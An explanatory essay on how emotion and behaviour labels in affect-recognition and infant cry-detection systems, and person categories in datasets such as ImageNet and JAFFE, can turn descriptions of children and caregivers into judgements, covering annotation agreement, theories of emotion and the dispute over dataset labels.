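# How emotion and behaviour labels in video-recognition models carry judgements about caregiving

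## How one video of a crying child can carry different labels

Affect recognition is the branch of computing in which programs assign emotions, or emotional behaviour, to people from recordings of their faces, voices and movements. According to *Affective Video Content Analysis*, a review by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), Rosalind Picard named the wider field affective computing in 1997, and the first public contest in recognising emotion from video followed in 2013. Uses of affect recognition with young children include cry alarms, temperament studies, autism screening and the scoring of parents in research.

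An affect-recognition model is a program that labels people's emotions or behaviour from their face, voice or movement, using only the labels its designers gave it. A clip of a wailing baby can be labelled "crying", "sad" or "negative emotion". The choice of label also matters to the baby's caregiver, because a count of any of these labels can end up being used to describe how well a parent copes.

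### How a model acquires its labels

Xue and colleagues divide the work into three stages: people label clips by hand, a program extracts measurable features from the recordings, and the program then learns to map those features to labels. The labelling stage matters most for caregivers. Before it starts, the designers settle a label taxonomy, which is the list of permitted labels and the rules for choosing between them. Annotators then watch each clip and pick from the list. Their choice becomes the target label, and training adjusts the model to match it as often as possible. The designers keep some labelled clips out of training, run the finished model on them, and report how often it reproduces the annotators' choices.

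A score of 90% on such a test means that the model's label matches the annotators' label on nine clips in ten. If the annotators misread the child, a model that reproduces their labels perfectly will repeat the mistake and still score 100%.

*EmoVid* (2025), a dataset of emotional video, used a fairly typical labelling procedure. Three annotators independently watched each of 3,600 clips from films and animation, with the sound on, and chose one of eight emotions or "no specific emotion". *EmoVid* kept a clip if at least two of the three agreed. This rule is looser than it sounds, because three people picking at random from the nine options would produce at least two matching answers about 31% of the time. It also discards clips on which all three annotators differ, so the model is neither trained nor tested on them, although it will have to process many ambiguous moments when used in people's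 homes.

A vision-language model is a general model that takes images or video with a text prompt and answers in words. It needs no special training on the taxonomy, but someone still has to either list the labels in the prompt or let the model use whatever emotion words it learned from its general training data.

### Four kinds of label

A ten-second video might show an eight-month-old wailing on a rug while an adult folds laundry a few metres away. Annotators could give it four kinds of label. These differ in inference level, which is how far the annotator must go beyond what can be seen or heard.

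| Kind of label | Example | What the annotator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour label | "crying" | Whether the sounds and movements fit a written description |
| Valence label | "negative emotion" | Whether the child's state is unpleasant |
| Emotion-category label | "sad" | Which unpleasant state it is: sadness, anger, fear or something else |
| Caregiver-quality label | "unresponsive" | What the child needed, what the adult noticed and could have done, and whether that was good enough |

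A behaviour label names something an observer can see or hear. *Darwin's Duchenne* (Mattson, Cohn and colleagues, 2013) describes an infant's "cry-face" as an open mouth with the lips stretched sideways. Observers can check a still frame for these features without judging the baby's mood. A valence label only places a state on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, while an emotion-category label names a particular inferred feeling. A caregiver-quality label, such as a psychologist's score for a parent's sensitivity, rates the adult or the relationship.

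The inference a label requires is easy to confuse with its breadth. "Negative emotion" requires less inference than "sad" because the annotator does not have to decide which unpleasant state the child is in. But it covers far more moments in a day, which makes a large difference when labels are counted.

All four kinds of label have legitimate uses. A parent in another room wants to know that the baby is crying and can work out the rest on arrival. A study of temperament may need only a measure of how prone a child is to distress. Families and clinicians talk in emotion words, and a rating of the adult may determine which family gets help. Problems arise when a label collected for one of these purposes is used for another.

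### Why crying does not imply sadness

Research on crying gives little support for the step from "crying" to "sad". Zickfeld and Grüning (2026), in *The Control-Arousal Signal (CAS) Model*, treat crying as the motor part of an emotion, the part that moves muscles and glands, and one that can accompany many different feelings. In their model, a person cries only when they perceive a loss of control, relative to whatever control they had before, and their bodily arousal suddenly rises at the same time. A sad child may sit quietly, because sadness without crying is a low-arousal state, whereas sadness with crying shows heightened physiological activity. Anger usually combines high arousal with a sense of control, and so passes without tears, but a furious child who feels powerless may well cry.

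The model is a proposal, and the evidence on arousal is mostly correlational, but the point about sadness doesn't depend on the model. In a supplement, Zickfeld and Grüning tabulate 18 theories of crying, starting with Darwin's in 1872, and list the emotions that each theory connects with crying. Nine of the theories include sadness, and only one of those nine includes sadness alone. Anger, guilt, joy, relief and pride also appear in the table. The entry for a theory centred on infant separation, which traces crying to a circuit in the mammalian brain, is simply distress.

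Babies typically shed no emotional tears until they are two or three months old, so an annotation rule that requires tears would miss their crying before then. Infant crying also reduces arousal indirectly, by bringing a caregiver who feeds or changes the baby. Although crying is the most observable of these labels, researchers have no agreed definition of when an episode begins, so anyone who counts episodes has to choose whether to start from the first facial movement, the first sound or the first tear.

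Research on infant temperament supports this. *The Infant Version of the Laboratory Temperament Assessment Battery (Lab-TAB)*, which describes a set of staged tests for babies, treats crying as a sign of both fear and anger. The two are distinguished by the rest of the behaviour, since a fearful infant tends to withdraw and an angry one to approach. Researchers often pool fear, anger and sadness into a single factor, "negative affectivity". *A framework for infants’ emerging affect-cognition interface* reports that sad and angry faces frequently blend from about four months of age, and researchers disagree about whether the blend reflects one undifferentiated bad feeling or two feelings at once. An annotator who has to label such a face either "sad" or "angry" is therefore guessing at a question researchers have not resolved.

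The sound of a cry also doesn't reveal its cause, at least among the most common causes. In *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023) recorded 24 babies at home between the ages of 15 days and three and a half months, and analysed 39,201 cries. A machine-learning classifier sorted the cries into hunger, discomfort and isolation with 36% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Adult listeners did no better. One group scored 34.8% after hearing many cries from one baby, and another scored 35.4% after being told the correct answer for every training cry. Parents were no more accurate than non-parents. The cries were short and played without context, and other studies have found that listeners can tell severe pain from mild discomfort. This evidence suggests that a cry conveys roughly how distressed a baby is, and that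 a parent who knows the last feed was three hours ago relies on that knowledge as much as on the cry.

### Whether a face shows an emotion at all

Emotion-category labels rely on an assumption that psychologists have disputed for decades. Basic-emotion theory, popularised by Paul Ekman, holds that people evolved a small set of distinct emotions (happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger), each with its own recognisable facial expression. Ekman showed photographs of posed faces to people in New Guinea and elsewhere, and they matched the faces to the expected emotions at rates well above chance. According to the review *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025), researchers have replicated that result over a hundred times.

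The same review also presents evidence against the basic-emotion view. When experimenters asked Himba people in Namibia to sort faces into piles without giving them any emotion words, their piles did not match those of Americans. A meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no dedicated circuit for each emotion. Defenders of that view have disputed both the methods and the interpretation.

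The main rival is psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. On this view, the brain builds an instance of sadness or fear from more general ingredients: bodily sensations of pleasantness and arousal, the situation, and concepts a person has learned from their language and culture. Perceiving someone else's emotion is likewise a best guess from all the available information, and the face alone doesn't determine it.

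Researchers disagree even more about infants. Barrett, in *Facial configurations in newborns*, argues that babies in their first year don't produce the adult-like configurations that researchers classify as emotional expressions, and that a pout before crying need not express sadness. *The Tromso Infant Faces Database (TIF)*, by contrast, reports all the basic emotions in 119 photographs of 18 infants aged 4 to 12 months. The photographers worked during ordinary social interaction and avoided frightening or hurting the babies. The photographs therefore show that infant faces can look fearful or angry to adults, but they don't independently confirm that a "fearful" baby had met anything frightening.

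Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, try to reconcile basic-emotion theory with constructed-emotion theory. They suggest that basic-emotion theory mostly concerns emotion, which they define as the body's survival-promoting response to an event, while constructed-emotion theory mostly concerns feeling, the mental representation of that response. Barrett and colleagues, in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, reject this division as a misrepresentation of their position. Newer versions of basic-emotion theory allow context to influence how people read a face, as *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* notes, but still treat prototypical expressions as signals of specific emotions.

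How much an annotator must infer to label a child "sad" depends on which theory of emotion is right. Under basic-emotion theory, an annotator who sees the prototypical sad face needs to infer little, whereas if Barrett is right, much of the judgement that the child is sad comes from the annotator. Training a model can't easily settle the dispute, because the model learns to reproduce whatever categories its labels contain.

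In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) gives practical reasons why designers keep using emotion categories: labelled data is expensive, a short list of emotions keeps the job manageable, and basic-emotion theory suggests to video researchers that faces directly reveal feelings. Mohammad considers many of the theory's tenets debunked. Mohammad still accepts emotion categories for some work on text, because people do talk about their feelings in those words, but holds that no system should claim to determine a person's emotional state from a face, a gait or an utterance.

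### Valence, arousal and how far annotators agree

Dimensional labels rate emotion on scales instead of choosing between named emotions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, sometimes called activation, runs from sluggish to agitated. Furious crying and silent dejection are equally unpleasant, but arousal is high in the first and low in the second. A taxonomy that records only valence labels both "negative emotion", although they look very different and may call for different responses from an adult.

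Whatever the taxonomy, designers usually have several annotators label the same clips and measure how well they agree. Raw percentages mislead here, because two people who both answer "not sad" almost every time will agree often without discerning anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two annotators each call 30 of 100 clips "sad" and agree on 80 clips, chance alone would give agreement of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each calls only 7 clips "sad" and they agree on 90, raw agreement is higher, but kappa falls to 0.23 because chance alone would give about 0.87. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same values for perfect and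 chance agreement, and can be used when many annotators have each seen different clips.

Agreement on emotion is often low. For *Chehre* (2026), a dataset of 2,111 short videos of facial expressions, an average of 30 viewers per video picked the label that fitted best, or "None". Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.305. Majority voting reduces such varied answers to one target label per clip, and the model then trains without the other answers.

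Observers who agree with one another may still disagree with the person they are observing. The most direct recent test used social-media posts (text, with images in over half of them) rather than video. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label 729 of their own posts from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral", then had strangers and five language models label the same posts. Kappa between outsiders and the people who wrote the posts ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed emotions and wrongly added ones, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32. Annotators who differed on at least two of those traits scored 0.28, and the language models, from 2023 and 2024, scored 0.40.

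The people who wrote the posts had to say which emotions the posts expressed, which is arguably easier than saying what they privately felt. But some of them probably labelled carelessly, and nobody else can verify a self-report, so part of the gap may be noise in their labels.

Other kinds of data show a similar gap. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports an average alpha of about 0.21 between outsiders' labels and participants' own in customer-service conversations. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) took models trained on observers' labels of podcast speech and tested them on 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated themselves. On their measure, where 1 also means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the models scored close to 0 for arousal and about 0.3 for valence. The valence score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 where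 the content seemed to matter personally to the speaker. Observers' labels are therefore some guide to feeling, but their value varies a lot with the material.

Infants can't report what they feel, so the error in the label "sad" is unknown, and not necessarily small. Every annotator is also decades past infancy. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, which can include the caregiver's behaviour. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues labelled each cry by the parental action that stopped it, so if feeding worked, they recorded the cause as hunger. This was a sensible method and more objective than the parents' opinion, which it matched in 75% of cases, but it means that a label apparently about the baby depends partly on what an adult did.

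### One hour of video, three response rates

The figures in this example are invented. A camera records an hour at home with one parent and one baby. A program marks each episode that fits its target label, then checks whether the parent responded to it within ten seconds by looking, speaking, touching or coming closer.

| Target label | Episodes | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "crying" | 4 | 4 | 100% |
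| "sad" | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| "negative emotion" | 20 | 8 | 40% |

To keep the sums simple, we can assume that all four cries also count as "sad" and all nine "sad" episodes as "negative emotion", although real cries often wouldn't count as sad, for the reasons above. Moving from "crying" to "sad" adds five episodes, perhaps pouts and a trembling lip, of which the parent answered two. "Negative emotion" adds eleven more, such as a grimace at a spoonful of peas or a grumble in the high chair, and the parent answered two of those. The parent's behaviour is the same under all three labels, but the response rate falls from 100% to 40% because the broader labels count more episodes.

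Model errors also lower the rate. If the program flagged another five moments, when the baby was content and the parent reasonably did nothing, the rate would drop to 8 out of 25, or 32%.

The narrowest label is not always fair. Some children in real difficulty go quiet, and a parent who ignored everything short of a full wail would still score 100% on "crying". A broad label might cover this quieter distress. The example still shows that none of the three percentages is a property of the parent, and that parents can't be compared if their videos were labelled under different taxonomies.

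### Four routes from description to judgement

A label moralises when it turns a description of what happened into a judgement of whether someone behaved well. It can do this by implying a cause, implying a duty to respond, setting what counts as normal, or widening what counts as a failure. Finding one of these mechanisms isn't enough to establish stigma, which requires evidence that the label has lowered actual people's standing, or led others to treat them worse, by marking them as deficient.

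The response rates above illustrate how a broad label can widen what counts as a failure to respond. Twelve of the twenty "negative emotion" episodes went unanswered, and a dashboard could list them as twelve missed responses, though most may have ended on their own within seconds. A cry detector that puts fussing and crying under one label has the same effect on a smaller scale.

Some labels imply a cause for the crying. "Hungry" describes the baby's state, but it also suggests that somebody hasn't fed the baby, so a log with nine "hungry" entries in a day reads differently from one with nine "crying" entries. "Sad" implies a cause less strongly, but people are usually sad about something, and in a home video the most visible candidate is the adult in the frame. Sound alone is a poor way to distinguish hunger from discomfort or isolation, so a label that names the cause from sound is close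 to a guess, and it may imply that a parent is at fault.

Even if crying is a signal, its function doesn't determine what a parent ought to do each time. Zickfeld and Grüning regard signalling a loss of control, and so drawing support, as the primary function of crying throughout life, and people in many countries report being more willing to help someone who is crying. It is easy to infer a duty to respond from this, and to see an unanswered cry as a lapse. But a parent may be holding another child, or waiting to see whether the baby settles back to sleep. A "response rate" includes every labelled episode in its denominator, and so treats each one as something the parent should have answered.

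Mohammad makes the argument about normality under the heading of human variability and machine normativeness. People differ widely in how they express emotions and in what they associate with them, but models learn from a limited set of expressions, often with a single majority label for each. A model therefore recognises some forms of expression and misses others, and its users gradually come to see the recognised forms as normal. Mohammad compares this with animated films, from which audiences worldwide learn what anger or delight is supposed to look like. The remedies in the ethics sheet include using more varied sources, recruiting annotators from more varied backgrounds, and publishing each annotator's label alongside the majority label. Mohammad admits that if every label is kept, someone has to separate valid minority readings from prejudice and error.

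Mohammad's argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and it is mainly about text. It seems to apply to home video too, except that two people's behaviour is compared at once. If most of the training clips show parents who answer a whimper with talk and a smile, the model may not label a parent who silently lays a hand on the baby's back as responding.

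## Insulting labels in ImageNet and the dispute over a set of expression photographs

The best-documented case of labels that insulted the people pictured is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million still images that researchers gathered from the internet and first presented in 2009. They built it to help programs recognise objects, and a neural network's win in the annual ImageNet contest in 2012 became a turning point for modern AI. The full collection also sorted photographs of people into 2,832 categories, some of which were slurs or judgements of a stranger's character.

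### Person categories from a dictionary

ImageNet's designers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. A dictionary needs entries for insults because people use them, but ImageNet aimed to illustrate WordNet's nouns with photographs, so including "loser" meant finding pictures of people to fit that label.

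*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), by a team that includes ImageNet's maintainers, describes how ImageNet's images were collected and labelled. The designers typed each term into several search engines, which returned the right kind of image only about 10% of the time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a term, its definition and a batch of candidate images, and clicked on every image that matched. A worker who saw a child in sunglasses under "loser" could leave the picture unclicked but could not suggest "child wearing sunglasses" instead. People also tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing.

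In 2009 ImageNet's designers dropped any category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur". This missed many insults that WordNet didn't flag. It also couldn't catch a word like "kleptomaniac", which is an ordinary dictionary entry but becomes an accusation when attached to a photograph of a woman on a beach towel.

### What ImageNet Roulette showed

For ten years these categories got little attention, because the contest used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. In 2019 Kate Crawford, a media scholar, and Trevor Paglen, an artist, trained a classifier on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the program boxed and labelled any face it found.

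*Excavating AI* (2019), the accompanying essay by Crawford and Paglen, gives examples from the dataset. The child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a young man drinking beer an "alcoholic", and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat a "snob". Crawford and Paglen argue that nouns range from descriptive to judgemental, and that ImageNet treats them all as the same sort of thing. For example, "man drinking beer" is a behaviour label, whereas "alcoholic" requires much more inference because it adds a history and a diagnosis that no single photograph could show, and many people would also hear blame in it.

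ImageNet Roulette showed that a model trained on insulting labels will apply them to new people. Its makers built it as a provocation, as Paglen calls it in *ImageNet Roulette*, so it didn't show that commercial products were doing the same. The insulting labels are well documented, but there is little evidence to support the fear that anyone treated the people in the original photographs worse because of them.

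### What the maintainers removed

According to Yang and colleagues, the maintainers began their own audit in September 2018, before the public row, and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. In a response quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen complained of "ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was" but applauded the team for taking a first step.

In the first stage of the audit, twelve graduate students flagged any category that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or "sensitive", meaning it could offend if applied wrongly. The sensitive categories included religions, sexual orientations and "orphan". In the second stage, crowd workers rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for how easily each brought a picture to mind, and the team classed anything below 4 as non-visual.

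| Result of the audit | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but non-visual | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and visual | 158 | 133,697 |
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

By the maintainers' own standard, fewer than 6% of the person categories were fit for training a model. They rejected more categories as unsafe than as non-visual, but the non-visual ones matter more for affect recognition, because a label can be inoffensive and still be impossible to verify from a picture. For example, "philanthropist" is a compliment, but a photograph can't show whether someone is one.

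The second-stage rating measured something slightly different from visibility, as Yang and colleagues admit. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because raters could picture a daughter they knew, although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Mother" scored 4.3 and stayed in. Its images mainly show women holding children, because search engines return those, although a woman is still a mother when her children are elsewhere. The label is not insulting, but its images train a model on a narrow range of what mothers look like.

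High accuracy doesn't show that a label is visual, because it can reflect a quirk in how someone collected the pictures. When the team trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, it was right on 63.8% of test images in the visual categories and 53.0% in the others. Yet it reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, which raters had judged non-visual. The search engines had returned mostly ancient artefacts, some of which didn't depict people, and the classifier had learned to recognise the artefacts.

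The maintainers also warned that calling a label "safe" means only that the word itself isn't offensive. They thought developers should decide for each application whether anyone can or should infer the label from a photograph.

### The same dictionary in other datasets

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) looked at two other datasets that, like ImageNet, were built on WordNet. Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures, had a racial slur among its categories, and its curators withdrew the whole dataset after the press covered a draft of the paper. Tencent ML-Images still contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's maintainers had marked unsafe, including "bad person", "orphan" and "mamma's boy". "Mamma's boy" insults a man and also disparages how his mother raised him.

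Prabhu and Birhane also examined consent, and counted no consensual images in any of the large datasets they listed, including ImageNet. Using commercial reverse image search, they easily identified real people in ImageNet's contest subset. Most were women photographed in swimwear or underwear, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors. Prabhu and Birhane withheld the details to protect these women. The same kind of search could connect a named person to an insulting label, which makes the feared harm more plausible, though they showed only that the identification is possible.

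### JAFFE and the difference between posing and feeling

Crawford and Paglen also criticised a much smaller dataset whose labels are not insulting. JAFFE, short for Japanese Female Facial Expression, contains 213 photographs of ten women posing the six expressions of Paul Ekman's basic-emotion theory and a neutral face. Michael Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba assembled it at Kyushu University in the 1990s.

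Crawford and Paglen object that the labels present posed expressions as real feelings. They argue that a photograph labelled "angry" shows a woman imitating anger in a laboratory, and that the label omits this fact. They also say the set rests on several assumptions: that photographs can show emotions, that there are six emotions plus a neutral state, and that a person's face has a fixed relationship to their true emotional state. They say JAFFE was intended to help machine-learning systems label emotions in new pictures.

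Lyons (2020), replying in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, calls this last claim "pure fiction". JAFFE's makers wanted to test a model of how the brain might represent facial expressions, and to explore how emotion categories relate to dimensions such as valence and arousal. They compared the model with people's judgements, and found that arranging the expressions by the faces' visual features alone, without labels, produced a pattern resembling the circle on which psychologists plot valence against arousal. They trained no machine-learning algorithm for the original article and reported no recognition rates in it. Lyons adds that the team could easily have photographed a larger and more varied group if they had wanted a training set.

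Lyons answers the charge about feelings by pointing out that JAFFE's makers always described the expressions as posed and never claimed that the women felt them. The download included a file named README_FIRST, with an explicit caveat about the image labels. On the number of emotions, Lyons says that neither JAFFE's makers nor Ekman ever claimed there were only six. Barrett, a critic of Ekman, has run an experiment with five expressions and a neutral face, but this doesn't mean Barrett believes there are only five emotions.

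The documentation also included more than one word per photograph. According to a project page for *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset*, 62 observers rated the images on a five-point scale for each basic expression. A face posed as fear could therefore score high on fear and fairly high on surprise. Another version of the page, for *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database*, describes the ratings as being on "6 emotion adjectives", so the project's own wording did not always distinguish expressions from emotions.

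Lyons's point about purpose seems right, even though it comes from someone defending their own work. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, complained that the journal *AI & Society* had reprinted Crawford and Paglen's essay almost unchanged. That November the journal published a *Correction* (2021) removing the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. Crawford and Paglen also concede in the essay that the expressions are performed, so the two sides never disagreed about what the photographs show.

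Crawford and Paglen's criticism is better supported when it concerns how other people use such labels, and some of the best evidence comes from Lyons. The computer-vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang proposed that he and Lyons work together on classifying expressions automatically, and their project was the first to use JAFFE as a training set. In the write-up, Zhang wanted to claim that their neural network recognised expressions more accurately than people do. Lyons vetoed the claim because it misread the observers' ratings. Later teams used JAFFE as a benchmark without one of its makers there to object, and Lyons doubts that many of them had thought much about the psychology of emotion.

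A caveat in a separate file is easy to lose. A 2024 library catalogue entry, *JAFFE Database*, lists the number of images, women and expressions but doesn't mention that the expressions are posed or that observers rated them. It even names S. D. Lalitha and K. K. Thyagharajan as the authors. A classifier trained on single labels loses the caveat completely. It learns to associate certain pixels with "sad" and will label a new face "sad" whether the person is posing, grieving or just tired. Lyons replies that most machine-learning studies using JAFFE are academic exercises that nobody could deploy. That limits the damage from JAFFE, but any dataset whose warnings are stored outside its labels can lose them in the same way.

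The most concrete harm in the dispute came from the critics' use of the photographs and had little to do with the labels. Crawford and Paglen showed JAFFE photographs at exhibitions in Milan and Paris without the women's permission, and images of the displays spread through social media and the press. Lyons found a picture clearly showing one woman's face on sale at Getty Images, and reports that she was "shocked and dismayed". Crawford had said that people who recognised themselves could ask for removal, but as Lyons points out, consent has to come first.

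### Who decides which labels annotators may use

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, give good reason not to blame annotators for a bad label. They studied an outsourcing company in Argentina and three online platforms used by workers in Venezuela, analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. Clients nearly always fixed the taxonomy in advance. Workers usually picked labels from a drop-down menu, and most of the software didn't let them add an option.

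Some of the label menus were hard to use honestly. One task asked workers to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" or "Ambiguous", categories that made little sense to many Latin American workers. Another offered "Male", "Female" and "Other", but reserved "Other" for boxes with no face in them, so workers could not use it for faces they were unsure about.

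Workers who disagreed with a taxonomy had little to gain by acting on their disagreement. The instructions included threats to ban workers or withhold their pay for low-quality answers, and quality meant matching the client's expectations. Dean, a machine-learning engineer at a client company, told the researchers that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines". Many of the Venezuelan workers had no comparable source of income. Platform workers also generally couldn't send feedback to the client.

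There were exceptions. The Argentine company helped its largest client draft instructions. In one project workers devised the vehicle labels themselves, although the client insisted on "neutral" Spanish rather than the words Argentines would use. Miceli and Posada recruited many workers through online groups and personal contacts, and studied mostly commercial tasks, so their findings may not apply to a small university team that writes its own coding manual.

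Their findings do make the agreement statistics that dataset designers publish harder to interpret. The Argentine company held "criteria alignment" meetings to make sure that everyone on a project thought the same way. Annotators trained like this could reach a high kappa on "sad" or "unresponsive" because the clips are clear or because they have all learned which labels the client wants, and readers can't tell which from the kappa alone.

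### What has happened to the datasets since

In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) released a cleaned version of the full dataset, along with a face-blurred version of the contest subset. Few developers seem to have switched. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) examined 65 models in a popular public library, including 20 that dated from after the clean-up. Only one of the 65 had been trained on the cleaned version, while 62 had been trained on the 2011 dataset or a company's own variant of it, which still contained the old person categories. Developers often retrain such models with new labels for a new task, so the insults may not appear in the finished product. Nobody knows how many commercial systems used the old data.

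The cleaned version also has problems. Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from the older version remained under a different label, including some that had moved from "lover" to "bosom". They also object to remaining categories such as "stranger", "grandma" and "mother", because each describes a relationship that a picture can't establish. A woman holding a child might be an aunt or a childminder.

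ImageNet Roulette is no longer online and exists only as an installation in museums and galleries. JAFFE is still available for non-commercial research. Its official record, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset*, prohibits redistribution and includes instructions to read two articles carefully, one of them Lyons's 2021 rebuttal. The 2024 catalogue entry links to a different website, so researchers who find the photographs there may never see those instructions.

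## Crying, fussing and hunger as labels in infant cry detection

A parent who uses a cry detector sees a label such as "crying", "fussy" or "hungry", but not the documentation behind it. Programs can detect crying, though much less reliably in homes than in laboratories. It is doubtful whether they can identify the cause, except perhaps when the baby is in pain.

### From sound to label

Most cry detectors work from sound rather than video. The detector cuts a recording into short windows and converts each one into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A neural network trained on labelled spectrograms scores each possible class, and the detector reports the highest-scoring one.

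The detector in *Infant Cry Detection In Noisy Environment Using Blueprint Separable Convolutions* (2025) uses five-second windows, long enough for at least one full cycle of crying. Its designers suggest that a monitor could save power by running the network only when the sound passes an energy threshold. *LMU-Based Sequential Learning and Posterior Ensemble Fusion for Cross-Domain Infant Cry Classification* (Jazaeri, Dajani and colleagues, 2026) uses one-second windows that overlap by 80%, so a new window starts every fifth of a second and ten seconds of sound produces 46 labels. Its detector discards adult speech, television and silence, and a separate program then tries to identify the cause of the remaining crying.

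To count cries from these window labels, someone has to decide how many seconds of quiet end an episode. A baby who keeps pausing for breath could be counted as having one episode or five, depending on that rule.

### Three ways to sort the same sounds

| Labels | What the annotator has to decide | What a parent learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Crying" or "not crying" | Whether the sound is a cry | That the baby is crying, but not how hard |
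| "Crying", "fussing" or "neutral" | How intense the distress is | Roughly how upset the baby is |
| "Hungry", "sleepy" or "uncomfortable" | What the baby needed | What to try first, if the label is right |

The two-class design is the simplest, but every grumble has to go into one of its two classes. The three-class design gives grumbling its own label. Li, Lavechin and colleagues (2025) report in their review of home-recording research, *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood*, that a 2018 research contest used the three-class design on 5,587 clips of 20 infants aged one to four months. They warn that even trained annotators can struggle to tell crying from fussing.

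Annotators can learn to agree on the boundary between crying and fussing. For *Robust Multi-Tier Infant-Centered Audio Understanding with Whisper via Structured Speaker Conditioning* (2026), research assistants labelled crying, fussing and babbling in about 17 hours of audio from 52 families. Two people annotated every file, and kappa was at least 0.80 for every label. Another laboratory might still put the boundary somewhere else.

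Labels that name a cause of crying, such as hunger, require the most inference. An annotator can confirm that a clip contains a cry by replaying it, but can't confirm that the baby was hungry that way.

### When crying disappears into "fussy"

A designer can also start with separate labels and merge them later. Chang, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Temporal Patterns in Applied Infant Affect Recognition*, did this with video of 26 infants aged six to nine months. Each infant sat strapped into a seat opposite a small humanoid robot. To encourage leg movements, the robot kicked, flashed lights or played a laughing sound when the infant moved a leg fast enough. It also needed to detect when a baby was too upset to take part.

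Annotators could label each video frame as alert, fussy, crying, drowsy or sleeping. They marked 84.3% of the data as alert, 13.4% as fussy and 2.3% as crying, and never used drowsy or sleeping. Chang and colleagues then merged crying into the "fussy" class, because the data contained so little crying and the two states looked similar. Crying makes up about 15% of the merged class.

A model trained on the merged label can't detect crying separately. It could miss every second of crying and still be right on 85% of the "fussy" class, and the published scores would not show the problem. A high "fussy" score doesn't identify crying either, because the model wasn't trained to tell the two apart.

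Merging crying and fussing made sense for the robot, which would try to soothe the baby in either case. Crying was also rare, partly because the researchers stopped a session if the infant became too distressed. If the original proportions held for the 230 minutes they analysed, the model had only about five minutes of crying to learn from. The merged label would be a problem if someone reused the model in a home monitor, where a parent might well want to know whether "fussy" means a grumble or a full wail.

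The annotators agreed on over 85% of labels, but chance alone would produce about 73% agreement if each used the labels in the proportions above. Agreement of 85% would then correspond to a kappa of only about 0.45.

Software located points on the face and body, and the model used the average, maximum and variability of these measurements over windows of half a second and up to 64 seconds. Chang and colleagues reported performance as AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen fussy moment higher than a randomly chosen alert one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best models reached 0.86 when the software had a clear view, but only 0.73 on all the data.

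When the camera lost the infant's face, it was often because the infant had turned to look at a parent. A camera-based detector may therefore work worst just when a baby is seeking comfort. The models were also least accurate just after switching from one label to the other, so a robot or monitor that waits for a reliable label will respond later.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards predicting "fussy", because unnecessary soothing does less harm than ignoring an upset baby. That is sensible for a robot, but if the same model were used to measure how often a parent responds to fussing, its false "fussy" labels would lower the parent's measured response rate.

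### Accuracy in real homes

Li and colleagues describe the most direct test of cry detection at home, by Yao and colleagues, who released 7.9 hours of annotated crying from recorders worn by infants. Yao and colleagues' detector, trained on five-second clips from homes, reached an F1 score of 61.3%. If misses and false alarms were equally common, it would have missed about four in ten crying clips, and about four in ten of its alerts would have been wrong. Models trained on laboratory crying did far worse on home recordings, where their F1 score was 23.6%, compared with 65.6% in the laboratory.

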